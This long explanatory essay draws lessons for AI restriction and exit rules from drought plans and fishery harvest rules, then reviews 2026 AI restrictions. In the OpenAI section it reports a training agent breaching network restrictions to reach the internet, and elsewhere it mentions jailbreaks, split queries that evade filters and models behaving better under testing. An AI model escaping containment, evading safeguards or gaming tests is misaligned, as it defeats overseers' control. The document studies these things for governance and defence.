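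A second rule used the same storage figure and had no gap. A 2001 agreement requires some of the water flowing into the reservoirs to continue downstream to protect the bays. The required amount is zero when storage is below 30 percent, 14,400 acre-feet a year from 30 to 40 percent, and 97,000 from 40 to 70 percent, according to KRIS 6 News' *TCEQ approves emergency order to pause reservoir water releases* (2026). (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The required flow therefore rises almost sevenfold at 40 percent, the same level at which the city can leave Stage 2 and let customers use more. Both changes slow the recovery. In August the state suspended the releases until storage passes 50 percent. Anyone designing a staged restriction should check which other rules depend on the same number.

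### Waiting periods and forecasts

A waiting period keeps restrictions in place until the recovery has lasted for a set time. Corpus Christi applies its wait of 15 consecutive days only to the Watch stage, which consists mostly of voluntary measures, so its compulsory limits can end as soon as storage rises above 50 percent.

The length of the wait depends on how far the indicator is from the exit level. Suppose each day's reading is independent of the others. If a reading is equally likely to be above or below the exit level, a run of 15 good days would take about 180 years on average, so the rule would rarely lift a restriction by chance. If each day has an 80 percent chance of being good, the average is 137 days. Even at 95 percent it is 23 days, because one bad reading restarts the count. Water levels change more smoothly than independent readings, so a real reservoir would usually take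 less time. A noisy test could take much longer, and its designers might do better to require 14 good readings out of 15.

A forecast can replace part of the wait before restrictions ease. Austin's lakes refilled to about 94 percent after heavy July rain, and the regional river authority expected them to stay above 1.4 million acre-feet for at least four months. According to the Austin Journal's *Austin returns to conservation stage as lakes refill after heavy rains*, the city then went straight from Stage 2 to its baseline stage. This spares people a needless wait after a large recovery and avoids a brief intermediate stage like the one in Corpus Christi. But it is only as reliable as the forecast, and nearly full lakes leave much more room for forecast error than a reservoir at 42 percent.

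### Making indicators comparable

The Edwards Aquifer's trigger levels are in feet for the well and cubic feet per second for the springs. These units don't show whether a well level of 650 feet is as unusual as a spring flow of 80 cubic feet per second. If one measure crosses its trigger far more often than the other, it will determine nearly all the stages, even if nobody intended that. In *Developing multiple indicators and triggers for drought plans*, Steinemann and Cavalcanti (2006) found that planners often choose indicators and triggers arbitrarily, and that many indicators are not statistically comparable. They developed methods to fix this and applied them to Georgia's first state drought plan.

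Different drought indices can give the same place different ratings. In March 2011, the Palmer Drought Severity Index, which estimates the balance of water in the soil, put New Mexico's Pecos River basin in moderate drought. An index of surface water supply put it in severe drought, and an index based only on rainfall put the whole state in moderate to extreme drought. *Spatial Patterns of Drought Triggers and Indicators* (Robine 2011), an undergraduate thesis on 44 state drought plans, reports these ratings and explains part of the disagreement. The Palmer index's classes are based on data from Iowa and Kansas, so "severe" drought is rarer in some places than in others. The rainfall index defines its classes by how often they occur, with severe drought 4.4 percent of the time and extreme drought 2.3 percent of the time.

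Steinemann and Cavalcanti's solution is to convert every indicator to a percentile of its own history. Fire agencies do the same with their indices, but in a drought the low values are the dangerous ones. A trigger at the 10th percentile then marks a month in the driest tenth on record, whichever indicator is used. *Developing and evaluating drought indicators for decision-making*, a later paper by Steinemann, Iacobellis and Cayan, also uses percentiles and draws on feedback from people who use the indicators.

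Percentiles make the indicators equally sensitive, but they don't show whether the triggers work well. Planners can test the triggers by applying the whole rule to past readings and counting how often the stage would have changed. These invented monthly percentiles run from January to December, after a wetter autumn: 24, 18, 22, 17, 15, 21, 19, 23, 27, 32, 29, 36. The table compares four rules that all use the 20th percentile as the entry level.

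| Rule | Stage changes | Months restricted | First restricted month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict whenever the reading is below 20 | 6 | 4 | February |
| Restrict whenever the three-month average is below 20 | 2 | 4 | April |
| Enter below 20, leave after two months in a row at 20 or more | 2 | 7 | February |
| Enter below 20, leave above 30 | 2 | 8 | February |

All three remedies reduce the number of stage changes from six to two. The average adds no months of restriction, but it starts the restriction two months late. The waiting period and the separate exit level start it on time but keep it on for three or four more months. The number of stage changes therefore can't be the only measure of a rule, since a plan that never restricted anyone would have none. Planners also need to check whether each rule would have triggered restrictions in the droughts that did damage, and how early.

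### What the gap costs

Those extra months are the drawback of hysteresis, in which a restriction outlasts the condition that caused it. In the example, the separate exit level avoids four changes of stage but adds four months of restriction. If the extra months have no benefit of their own, the separate level is worthwhile only if a change of stage is at least as burdensome as a month of restriction. That probably isn't true of a campfire ban that officials can announce on a sign, but it easily could be for a factory that has to change its equipment each time.

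In Corpus Christi, the gap probably added little to the 596 days of Stage 3. Storage rose from 7.7 percent in May to 36.9 percent in early August, so it can't have spent long between 20 and 30 percent. The gap above Stage 1 has had a longer effect. Storage was about 42 percent when that stage began and 40.2 percent 95 days later. If it never dipped below 40 percent in between, a plan without a gap would have imposed no compulsory limits on those days.

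Staying in Stage 1 longer places a fairly light burden on customers. According to the City of Corpus Christi's *Stage 1 FAQ* (2026), they may run sprinklers once a week, fill their pools, and wash their boats without paying a surcharge. Breaking the rules can still bring a fine of up to $500 a day, and the city can cut off the water after a second offense. The extra days also save some water, which makes a return to Stage 2 less likely. According to Zanoni, average household use fell from 6,000 to 4,500 gallons a month during Stage 3. Extending an AI restriction that has no effect on the indicator brings no similar benefit, so a wide gap between the thresholds for starting and ending it is harder to justify unless the readings are noisy or lifting it by mistake would do great harm.

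### What an exit rule for AI must specify

A rule for ending AI restrictions has to specify which tests count, how many a model must pass, who runs them and how long the results must hold. Percentiles are of limited use because models keep improving, so almost every new one would rank near the top of the historical record. The thresholds have to use a more stable measure, such as the share of attacks that get past a safeguard. For example, a rule could require a developer to restrict access to a model when more than 5 percent of test attacks succeed, and allow the developer to ease the restriction when no more than 2 percent do.

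The exit tests should at least include whatever tests led to the restriction, run with the same settings. Otherwise a developer could fail one test and have the restriction lifted by passing a different one. If there are several tests, the Edwards Aquifer's approach is a reasonable starting point, with one failure enough to restrict and a pass on all of them needed to ease. But if the tests are noisy, this approach can keep a safe model restricted. With five independent tests that each raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time, a safe model would pass all of them three rounds in a row only 46 percent of the time.

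The number of attempts matters as much as the level. If the true success rate of attacks is still 5 percent, a test with 100 attacks has about a 12 percent chance of showing a success rate of 2 percent or less. With 1,000 attacks, the chance is negligible. But a developer that ran the 100-attack test ten times, with new attacks each time, would have a 72 percent chance of at least one passing result. The rule therefore has to fix the number of runs beforehand and count all of them.

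Who runs the tests matters more for AI than for water, because an AI developer earns money when a restriction ends, while a city has little to gain from misreading its own reservoir. The developer's own tests may be good enough for starting a restriction, since it has no reason to invent a failure. For ending one, an outside tester should run the tests or repeat a random sample of them. The rule should also state whether a pass ends the restriction automatically or, as in Corpus Christi, only allows someone to end it.

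For an AI safeguard, the waiting period should require a minimum number of serious attacks as well as a number of days. Fifteen days above 50 percent are informative for a reservoir because people draw water from it every day, but a safeguard's surviving fifteen days in which nobody attacks it is no evidence of its strength. The rule also has to cover model updates. If every update restarted the wait, a company that updates monthly could never complete a 60-day period, but if no update did, the company could pass with one version and release another. One workable compromise is to restart the wait only after changes to the safeguard or to the abilities it covers, and to rerun a short version of the tests after other updates.

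Finally, the rule needs a default for when nobody does the tests. The Texas order that suspended the reservoir releases expires after 120 days, but is automatically extended for 60 more if storage is still below 50 percent. An expiry date like this works when someone is certain to check the indicator. A restriction on a dangerous AI ability should continue until the test results are in, because otherwise a developer could end it by not testing.

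## Harvest control rules: limits that slide with the indicator

Drought plans need gaps and waiting periods because restrictions change in steps, and customers notice each change. Many harvest control rules, the formulas that turn an estimate of a fish stock into a catch limit, contain a slope instead, so a small change in the stock changes the limit only slightly.

### A slope instead of a step

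A typical rule has a full harvest rate, an upper stock level and a lower one. Above the upper level, the fleet may take the full rate. Below the lower level, it may take nothing. Between them, the rate follows a straight line:

rate = full rate × (stock − lower level) / (upper level − lower level)

Suppose the full rate is 20 percent, the upper level is 100,000 tonnes and the lower level is 40,000 tonnes. A stock of 70,000 tonnes is halfway between the levels, so the rate is 10 percent and the catch limit is 7,000 tonnes. If the stock grows to 71,000 tonnes, the limit rises to about 7,300. If the rule instead allowed the full rate above 70,000 tonnes and no fishing below it, the same small change could move the limit from zero to about 14,000. A sloped rule therefore needs little hysteresis, and nobody gains much by disputing the last thousand tonnes of an estimate.

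A slope has the drawback of magnifying large errors. The table shows the effect when the true stock is 70 and the estimate is 30 percent too high or too low.

| Estimated stock | Harvest rate | Catch limit | Share of the true stock caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 3% | 1.5 | 2% |
| 70 | 10% | 7.0 | 10% |
| 91 | 17% | 15.5 | 22% |

Overestimating the stock by 30 percent more than doubles the catch, because the error raises both the harvest rate and the stock estimate that managers multiply by that rate. The fleet then takes a larger share of this depleted stock than the 20 percent intended for a healthy one. If the true stock were 130, the same error would raise the limit by only 30 percent, from 26 to 33.8. Managers therefore need the most accurate estimates when fish are scarce.

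A gentler slope makes the catch less sensitive to errors in the stock estimate. If the lower level were zero instead of 40, the overestimate would raise the catch by 69 percent instead of 121 percent. But the fleet would then take 9.8 instead of 7 from a depleted stock of 70, even when the estimate was right.

### Rules in use

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fishing in the northeast Atlantic, put its advice in the form of a harvest control rule in 2009, according to *ICES advisory framework 1977-2012*. *Shaping sustainable harvest boundaries for marine populations despite estimation bias* (Goto, Devine and colleagues, 2020) describes the version for North Sea saithe, a relative of cod. When the spawning stock is above 250,000 tonnes, the target fishing rate is 0.35, which means catching about 27 percent a year of the fish in the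 age groups the fleet mainly targets. Below that level, the rate falls in proportion to the stock, so at 125,000 tonnes it is half as high. The rate reaches zero only if the stock does, because the rule has no separate level at which fishing stops.

On the Pacific coast of the United States, the 40-10 rule for groundfish such as rockfish begins to reduce the catch limit when a stock falls below 40 percent of its estimated unfished size. The limit reaches zero at 10 percent. Managers also subtract a buffer for scientific uncertainty. Under the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026), the chance that the allowed catch exceeds the true overfishing limit may be no more than 45 percent. If the error in estimates of that limit follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.5, a 45 percent chance requires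 a buffer of only about 6 percent. Still, the council has stated how much risk it accepts, so people can debate whether that amount is right.

Some rules also cap how much the limit can change from one year to the next. Crews and processing plants can plan more easily for a change of at most 20 percent than for a limit that might halve. But the stock may fall faster than the cap allows managers to respond. If the limit is 100 and the formula calls for 30, cuts of 20 percent a year take six years to reach that level.

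Managers can avoid this by treating increases and cuts differently. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Application of the British Columbia Sablefish (Anoplopoma fimbria) Management Procedure* (2025) describes a rule that blocks increases of less than 200 tonnes, which could disturb the market for little benefit, but puts no cap on cuts. For South African sardine and anchovy, whose numbers fluctuate widely, managers can suspend the cap on cuts if the stock appears to have fallen below a danger level, as Butterworth (2008) explains in *Some Lessons from Implementing Management Procedures*.

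### Testing the whole rule on a simulated stock

A fishery manager can't try ten rules on the same sea and keep the best one. Closed-loop simulation is the substitute. It works as follows:

1. Researchers build a simulated stock in which births, growth and deaths vary at random. They fit it to past data, and unlike real managers they always know its true size.
2. They generate the surveys and catch reports that managers would receive, with realistic errors.
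3. They estimate the stock from those data alone.
4. They put the estimate into the harvest control rule and obtain a catch limit.
5. They subtract the catch from the simulated stock. To represent imperfect compliance, they can make the fleet take more than the limit or report less than it takes.
6. They move on to the next year and repeat the process for decades. Then they run the whole simulation hundreds or thousands of times and record the catches, how much the limit changed each year, and how often the stock fell below a danger level.

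Working through one run by hand shows what the loop adds. Suppose the rule from the earlier example applies to a stock that starts at 100 and naturally grows by 0.4 × stock × (1 − stock/200) each year. At 100, it grows by 20, exactly the catch that the rule allows, so with perfect estimates the stock stays at 100. Now suppose managers overestimate the stock by 30 percent every year.

| Year | True stock | Managers' estimate | Catch limit |
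|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 130 | 26.0 |
| 5 | 83 | 108 | 21.6 |
| 10 | 76 | 98 | 19.2 |
| Eventually | 75 | 98 | 18.8 |

The stock shrinks by a quarter and then stabilizes, because the estimate falls along with it and the rule reduces the catch. If managers had fixed the limit at the first year's 26, the fish would have run out in the eleventh year. Feedback makes the rule fairly tolerant of a constant error but doesn't reveal the error, and in the end managers believe the stock is almost exactly at its upper level.

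### What the simulations found

For saithe, Goto and colleagues fitted the simulated stock to data from 1967 to 2017 and ran it forward 21 years, 1,000 times for each scenario. They made the assessment overestimate the stock and underestimate fishing by 10 to 50 percent. In the first five years, catches were 15 to 44 percent higher than without the bias, and the risk of depletion rose as much as 17-fold. They defined this risk as the highest chance in any one year that the spawning stock would be below 107,297 tonnes, the lowest level on record.

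The extra catch was temporary. By the last ten years, catches were back to about 113,000 tonnes a year, the same as without the bias, but the stock was up to 35 percent smaller and the limit varied more from year to year. The risk was still 2 to 13 times as high. The existing rule kept it at or below the accepted 5 percent only if the bias was no more than about 16 percent.

Goto and colleagues then searched for settings that would work despite the bias. The best ones began reducing catches at 260,000 to 310,000 tonnes instead of 250,000, and lowered the target rate from 0.35 to between 0.25 and 0.33. Long-term catches stayed within 3 percent of those without bias, which suggests that a more cautious rule may reduce catches very little. However, the researchers knew the size of the bias in each scenario when they chose its settings. Managers who knew that could correct their estimate instead.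 In practice, they would have to choose one setting for a range of possible errors, and some of the caution would be unnecessary.

Mazur, Cadrin and colleagues (2021) simulated four rules for the badly depleted Gulf of Maine cod in *Evaluation of Alternative Harvest Control Rules for New England Groundfish*. The rules were a slope, the same slope with a 20 percent cap on yearly changes, a rule based on the probability of overfishing, and a small step down in the fishing rate. When the assessment was accurate, all four rebuilt the cod in nine or ten years.

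The results were very different when the assessment used the wrong natural death rate. In the simulated sea, the share of cod that would die each year without fishing had risen from about 18 to 33 percent, but the assessment still used the old figure and at first overestimated the stock. The cod never recovered to the target under three of the rules, and under the capped slope they did so for only two years. The type of error in the assessment affected the long-term state of the stock more than the choice of rule did. Butterworth likewise notes that wrong assumptions about how a fishery works usually do more damage in simulations than random errors in the data.

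With accurate assessments, the cap kept catches lower for years while the cod recovered. It also didn't give the steadiest catches in the long run, because a 20 percent change in a larger catch is more fish. When the assessments used the wrong death rate, the cap eventually gave the highest and steadiest catches of the four, probably because it delayed increases based on overestimates. A cap on increases can therefore protect against overestimates, but a cap on cuts delays the response to a real decline.

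More frequent assessments also helped. Mazur and colleagues ran a harder scenario in which the assumed death rate was wrong and warmer water also reduced the number of young cod. With an assessment every two years, the stock stayed around the level below which it counts as overfished. With one every year, it ended up above that level under all four rules, although two of them allowed more overfishing at first. All these runs assumed that the fleet caught exactly what the rule allowed, so they don't show what would happen if fishers cheated.

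In British Columbia, managers have used simulation to choose a rule and then set real limits with it. Cox, Kronlund and Benson (2013), in *The roles of biological reference points and operational control points*, compared two rules for sablefish, a deep-water species. Both would probably keep the stock above its danger level even if assessments persistently overestimated the stock's size. The fishing industry preferred the slightly less cautious rule, which would avoid short-term losses of CAN$2.7 million to 10 million a year, or 10 to 50 percent of the value of the catch. Without the simulation, it would have been hard to tell whether the stricter rule added enough safety to justify that loss.

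The current sablefish rule allows no fishing when the stock is at or below 40 percent of the size that would support the largest sustainable catch, and the full rate above 60 percent, with a steep rise in between. Before adopting it, scientists tested several full rates, from 5.5 to 7.5 percent, on five versions of the simulated stock. To pass, a rate had to keep enough spawning females in the sea in 95 percent of years over two sablefish generations, or 36 years. Fisheries and Oceans Canada reports that all the rates passed this and the other conservation tests, and managers adopted 6.4 percent.

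For the 2025–26 season, the estimate was 53,753 tonnes, well above the slope, so the limit was 6.4 percent of that, or 3,440 tonnes. The increase of 411 tonnes from the year before went ahead because it exceeded 200 tonnes.

### When the simulation no longer fits

A simulation covers only the conditions its designers thought of, so managers often add an exceptional circumstances clause defining when they may depart from the rule or revise it early. Butterworth warns that such a clause can bring back the tinkering the rule was meant to prevent. He recommends that managers use it only with compelling evidence, mainly that the stock has moved outside the range in which simulations showed the rule to be safe. They have to keep making ordinary assessments to know whether this has happened.

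In South Africa, exceptional circumstances have occurred more often than the simulations predicted. Scientists could test a wider range of conditions to make these surprises rarer, but the resulting rule would almost certainly set lower catches in the short term, and the industry would dispute the range. Butterworth thinks more surprises are acceptable in exchange for a rule that everyone agrees to.

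The 2024 sablefish survey shows how hard it can be to recognize an exception. It caught 59 kilograms per trap, 40 percent more than the previous record. That could mean a large new generation of fish, but the survey also put fewer traps in the deepest water, where catches tend to be lower. The assessment largely discounted the record catch, and its estimate rose by less than 2 percent between the start of 2024 and the start of 2025. Fisheries and Oceans Canada had no formal test for whether the real fishery had moved outside the simulated range. It recommended comparing actual surveys and catches with the simulated ones, and planned to examine the 2024 result in the next full revision of the model.

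Harvest control rules also need to cover missing data. The International Whaling Commission's procedure gradually lowers catch limits if too long passes without a new survey, and allows larger catches when surveys are more precise. This gives anyone who wants to catch more whales a reason to pay for better surveys.

Climate change causes a slower problem, because the levels at either end of the slope depend on how many fish the sea can support. In the New England simulations, warming reduced the number of young cod, and under three of the four rules the rebuilt stock later fell below its target even when the assessment tracked the stock well. ICES's *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) generally treats such levels as valid for at most 5 to 10 years. Managers who keep the old levels may restrict fishing to achieve a recovery that is no longer possible, but updating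 the levels may lead them to call a depleted stock healthy. Fire agencies face the same choice when deciding whether to update their percentiles.

One answer is to include environmental conditions in the rule, but this is uncommon. *Harvest control rules in modern fisheries management* (Kvamsdal, Eide and colleagues, 2016) examined six fisheries or groups of fisheries, and only the rule for Pacific sardine did so explicitly.

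### How catch rates hid the collapse of northern cod

An error in an estimate does the most harm when it grows with the danger. For most of the 18th and 19th centuries, fishers took 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes of northern cod a year off Newfoundland and Labrador. Industrial trawlers raised the catch to 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Hakai Magazine, and the stock fell steeply. Canada later restricted foreign fleets and set lower catches so the cod could recover. By 1983, managers believed the spawning stock had reached their target of 1.2 to 1.8 million tonnes.

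In the 1980s, scientists estimated the cod stock partly from commercial catch rates, or how much a trawler caught for a given amount of fishing. Those rates stayed high while the cod declined, because trawlers go where the fish are. Suppose a stock is spread evenly across ten fishing grounds, then disappears from eight while the other two hold as many fish as before. Boats that move to those two grounds catch as much per hour as ever, although 80 percent of the fish are gone. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, and the moratorium lasted until 2024.

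It's less clear how much the misleading catch rates contributed to the collapse. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, re-estimated the stock using only research surveys and compared the results. Catch rates had helped to inflate the estimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the assumed link between catch rate and stock size was a significant cause of the collapse. One of several competing explanations listed by Fisheries and Oceans Canada is that fishing increased massively after the mid-1980s and the research surveys themselves missed the decline. Catch rates were still a poor guide to the whole stock. Even after the closure, catch rates in a small monitoring fishery near the shore were above normal commercial levels while offshore surveys showed a steep decline.

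An AI developer that measures misuse by counting what its filters block could make a similar mistake. If attackers switch to a method that the filters don't recognize, the count may fall while misuse grows. The sablefish survey avoids the trawlers' bias by setting traps at randomly chosen places, and a developer could similarly have reviewers read a random sample of conversations, including ones that no filter flagged. This would work for common kinds of misuse but not for very rare ones. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, a sample of 10,000 has only a 1 percent chance of including one.

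### Which AI limits could slide

A restriction can usefully slide if the activity it limits comes in amounts and a smaller amount does proportionately less harm. Many limits on AI can be adjusted by degree. A developer can change how many people may use a model, how much each may use it, and how readily a filter blocks a conversation. It can also change how long an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, may work before a person has to approve its next step.

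The time an agent may work alone is probably the best limit to adjust this way. Suppose a developer counts serious unauthorized actions in tests, such as deleting files without permission. The agent may work alone for eight hours if the rate is no higher than 1 per 10,000 tasks, and not at all if it is 10 or more. A straight line between those two points gives 5.3 hours at a rate of 4. A somewhat worse result would then mean more frequent checks instead of a shutdown.

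The test would have to be large. If the true rate were 4 per 10,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks could easily produce a count of 2 or 6 by chance, which would set the limit at 7.1 or 3.6 hours. With 100,000 tasks, the limit would usually fall between 4.8 and 5.9 hours. The developer could also borrow from the sablefish rule by ignoring small improvements and making cuts immediately, and from the whaling rule by shortening the permitted time as the latest test results got older. But a sliding limit makes sense only if shorter runs are safer. If an agent can take an action that does irreversible damage in its first minute, that action needs to be blocked whatever the time limit.

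Limiting the number of users is a less reliable control because its effect depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a model has 10 million users, 100 of them want to do serious harm with it, and each of those 100 has an independent 5 percent chance of succeeding. The developer then limits access to a random share of the users.

| Users admitted | Would-be attackers among them | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
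|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 5 | 99% |
| 5 million | 50 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1 million | 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |

Halving the number of users halves the damage from fraud, but it hardly helps if a single successful attack would be a catastrophe. The developer would then have to exclude nearly everyone before the risk became small. Choosing users by checking who they are would work better than choosing at random, provided attackers couldn't pass the check.

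Usage limits have a similar weakness. A daily allowance slows someone who wants to scan millions of lines of code for security flaws, but not someone who needs ten good answers about a pathogen. An attacker may also open several accounts to get around the limit.

Some decisions are all-or-nothing. A developer can't usefully publish half of a model's weights, and if it gives them to a thousand strangers, any one of them can pass them on to everyone else. Keeping a model that thieves could steal is also all-or-nothing, since one theft is enough. These decisions need a step, with the trigger set early enough to allow for errors in the tests. One rule could combine a slope and a step, reducing the permitted working time as test results got worse and requiring the developer to withdraw the model beyond a certain point.

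### What an AI simulation would need

A closed-loop simulation of such a rule would need the same parts as one for fish, except that a series of increasingly capable models, and the people who use and misuse them, would replace the stock. Simulated tests would measure the models' abilities with error, the rule would set the limits, and some developers and users would break them. Researchers would then compare the harm that remained with the useful work the limits prevented.

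Developers could already estimate some of this. They can repeat a test to see how much its score varies and count how many harmless requests a filter blocks. They know how often they release models and how long the tests take. They could also account for models behaving better when they recognize a test, although nobody knows how large that effect will be in future models.

The link between test scores and harm is much harder to specify. Experts and forecasters expected AI to more than double novices' success rate in the laboratory trial, but it made no clear difference. No one knows how many people would attempt a catastrophic attack, or how many of them would switch to another company's model if one company tightened its limits. That last number determines the feedback, because if everyone switched, the restriction would lower that company's misuse count without reducing the harm. A simulated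 fishery also has a known measure of failure, such as a spawning stock below 107,297 tonnes, while people disagree enormously about how large an AI catastrophe could be.

Time is another difficulty. The saithe model used 51 years of data, and developing a rule in South Africa has typically taken 15 months. An AI company may release several AI models in that time, so a simulation for AI would have to allow for abilities that no earlier AI model had.

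Researchers could still try each rule on several versions of the world, as the sablefish scientists did, and reject any that does badly in a plausible one. This could expose mechanical faults such as slow responses, though it wouldn't show that the surviving rules were safe. Suppose that the measured abilities of new models double every six months and the latest test results are four months old. The newest model would then be about 1.6 times as capable as the results suggest, so they would understate its abilities by 37 percent even if the tests were perfect. The saithe rule became unsafe when the bias exceeded about 16 percent. An AI rule might tolerate more or less bias, and a simulation could show how often developers would have to test to stay within its limit.

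## What lowers AI risk and which restrictions can be undone

Drought restrictions can end because rain refills reservoirs, and catch limits can rise because fish breed. By contrast, the most capable AI model does not become less capable, and some developer usually trains a better one within months. A restriction that could end only when capability fell would probably never end. Developers can safely ease restrictions only if something other than the model's abilities improves.

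### What can fall

It helps to split the risk into parts. Suppose the number of successful cyberattacks that a model makes possible each year is:

successes = attackers with access × share who get past the safeguards × share who then get a working attack × share whose attack finds a vulnerable target

The model's ability mainly determines how often an attacker gets a working attack. Developers and defenders can reduce the other parts of the risk, as in this invented example.

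| Situation | Attackers with access | Get past safeguards | Get a working attack | Find a vulnerable target | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2 |
| Stronger safeguards | 100 | 2% | 50% | 40% | 0.4 |
| Repaired software | 100 | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Narrower access | 20 | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.4 |
| Better model, nothing else changed | 100 | 10% | 100% | 40% | 4 |
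| Better model, all three improvements | 20 | 2% | 100% | 10% | 0.04 |

The better model alone doubles the risk, but with all three improvements the risk falls to a fiftieth of its starting level. The real reduction would be smaller, because an attacker skilled enough to get past the filters is probably also good at finding unrepaired targets.

Developers control safeguards most directly, and can test them before easing a restriction. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra was better at hacking. Because a new jailbreak can defeat a safeguard that has passed its tests, developers need to keep testing it after they ease a restriction that depended on it.

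Making a safeguard more precise can ease the burden on users without adding risk. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to interrupt some legitimate work at launch, including work with no obvious connection to security, and planned to reduce these interruptions as it adjusted the system.

Repaired software protects against every model, including other companies' models and those with no safeguards, but only once people have installed it. While testing its own defenses in September, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run code on other people's systems. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a change to Brotli's source code had removed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but no new version came out at the time, so systems running the released version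 stayed vulnerable for months. An exit rule should therefore count the systems running repaired software, because counting the flaws found or corrected in the code could make defenses look much better than they are.

The vulnerable share can also rise again, because a better model may find flaws that earlier ones missed. Defenses against biological weapons, such as vaccines and better ventilation, usually take much longer to put in place than a software update.

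Narrowing access to a model or withdrawing it lowers the risk only while the measure lasts. If a developer restores access to the same people and nothing else has changed, the risk returns to where it was, so a drop in risk caused by the restriction is not a reason to lift it. These measures are useful mainly because they give people time to improve safeguards and defenses. Withdrawal works only if nobody outside the company has a copy of the weights.

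Developers may also learn that they overestimated the danger, much as a new survey may show more fish than managers thought. The laboratory trial that included Claude Opus 4 gave some evidence of such an overestimate, but it was too weak to settle the question. OpenAI worried that Astra's perfect score on one hacking test might reflect answers the model had seen in training, so it built a test from newer flaws, but Astra still did well. A lower estimate for one model is a good reason to ease a restriction on it, but the next model needs its own tests.

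Exit rules for AI therefore must depend mostly on safeguards and defenses. The companies' commitments to halt development, which METR found in their policies, already imply this because they allow work to restart once the protections are ready.

### Four restrictions from 2026

Four restrictions that companies or officials imposed in 2026 show how this works in practice.

| Restriction | What prompted it | Who decided | What ended it or could end it | Rule set beforehand |
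|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from April 7 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic | New safeguards, which allowed a public release on June 9 | No hacking threshold in its main safety policy |
| OpenAI's frontier training, September 20 to October 1 | A model reached the internet | OpenAI | Repairs and further security tests | For stopping a run, but not for restarting after a general pause |
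| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI | A different model, released in November | Internal standards |
| Waymo's freeway rides, from November 11 | Cars entered a construction closure | California, then Waymo | Probably a software fix that satisfies the state | No known numerical trigger |

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, by the time Anthropic announced the restriction on April 7. The company gave roughly 50 organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access through a program called Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in important software. Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, partly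 because he expected similar abilities to spread soon.

Anthropic eased the restriction in two steps. On June 2, after several weeks of work with its partners, software maintainers and the US government, it extended access to about 150 more organizations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. A week later, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Nine weeks before that release, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview "too dangerous to release," according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) added that the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

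Capability did not fall in those nine weeks. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. The two differ mainly in their safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5 about a sensitive hacking topic, the system sends the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and according to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic did not design it to be "safe for general use."

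So the public gained a more capable model than the one Anthropic had held back, but most users still could not get its full help with hacking. That was a sensible way to ease the restriction, provided the system detects dangerous questions even when an attacker disguises them or splits them into harmless-looking parts.

Anthropic had no public exit rule. The four thresholds in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* cover weapons, sabotage and automated research, but not hacking by users. For example, a rule could have allowed a public release once fewer than 1 percent of test attacks got hacking help from the full model and the partners had repaired 80 percent of the flaws they had found. Those figures are invented, and other people might prefer stricter ones. If Anthropic had published figures like these in April, outsiders could have checked in June whether it had met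 them. The count of 10,000 flaws can't replace such a check, because finding more flaws could mean that the software is getting safer or that it was worse than anyone thought.

The program has since become a more permanent system with three levels of access, and security teams apply for the level that suits their work. The system resembles a staged restriction based on who the user is.

### OpenAI's September pause

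A failed safeguard led to OpenAI's pause. On September 20, an AI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web offline. It found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

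OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Assumptions like these make good triggers because experts can usually agree on whether a model got onto the internet, even though they may disagree for months about how dangerous it is.

OpenAI already had a rule for stopping a single run. According to Fortune (2026), its automated tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm then begins. The general pause went further, and OpenAI set the conditions for ending it only after the incident. It would first confirm that it had closed the gap, then do more red-teaming (deliberately attacking its own system to find weaknesses). In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models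 after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) quoted a looser statement that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards."

For the red-teaming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, and the company fixed them. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, with no access to the live internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later described lasting changes. The company's strongest models now test the containment continually, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

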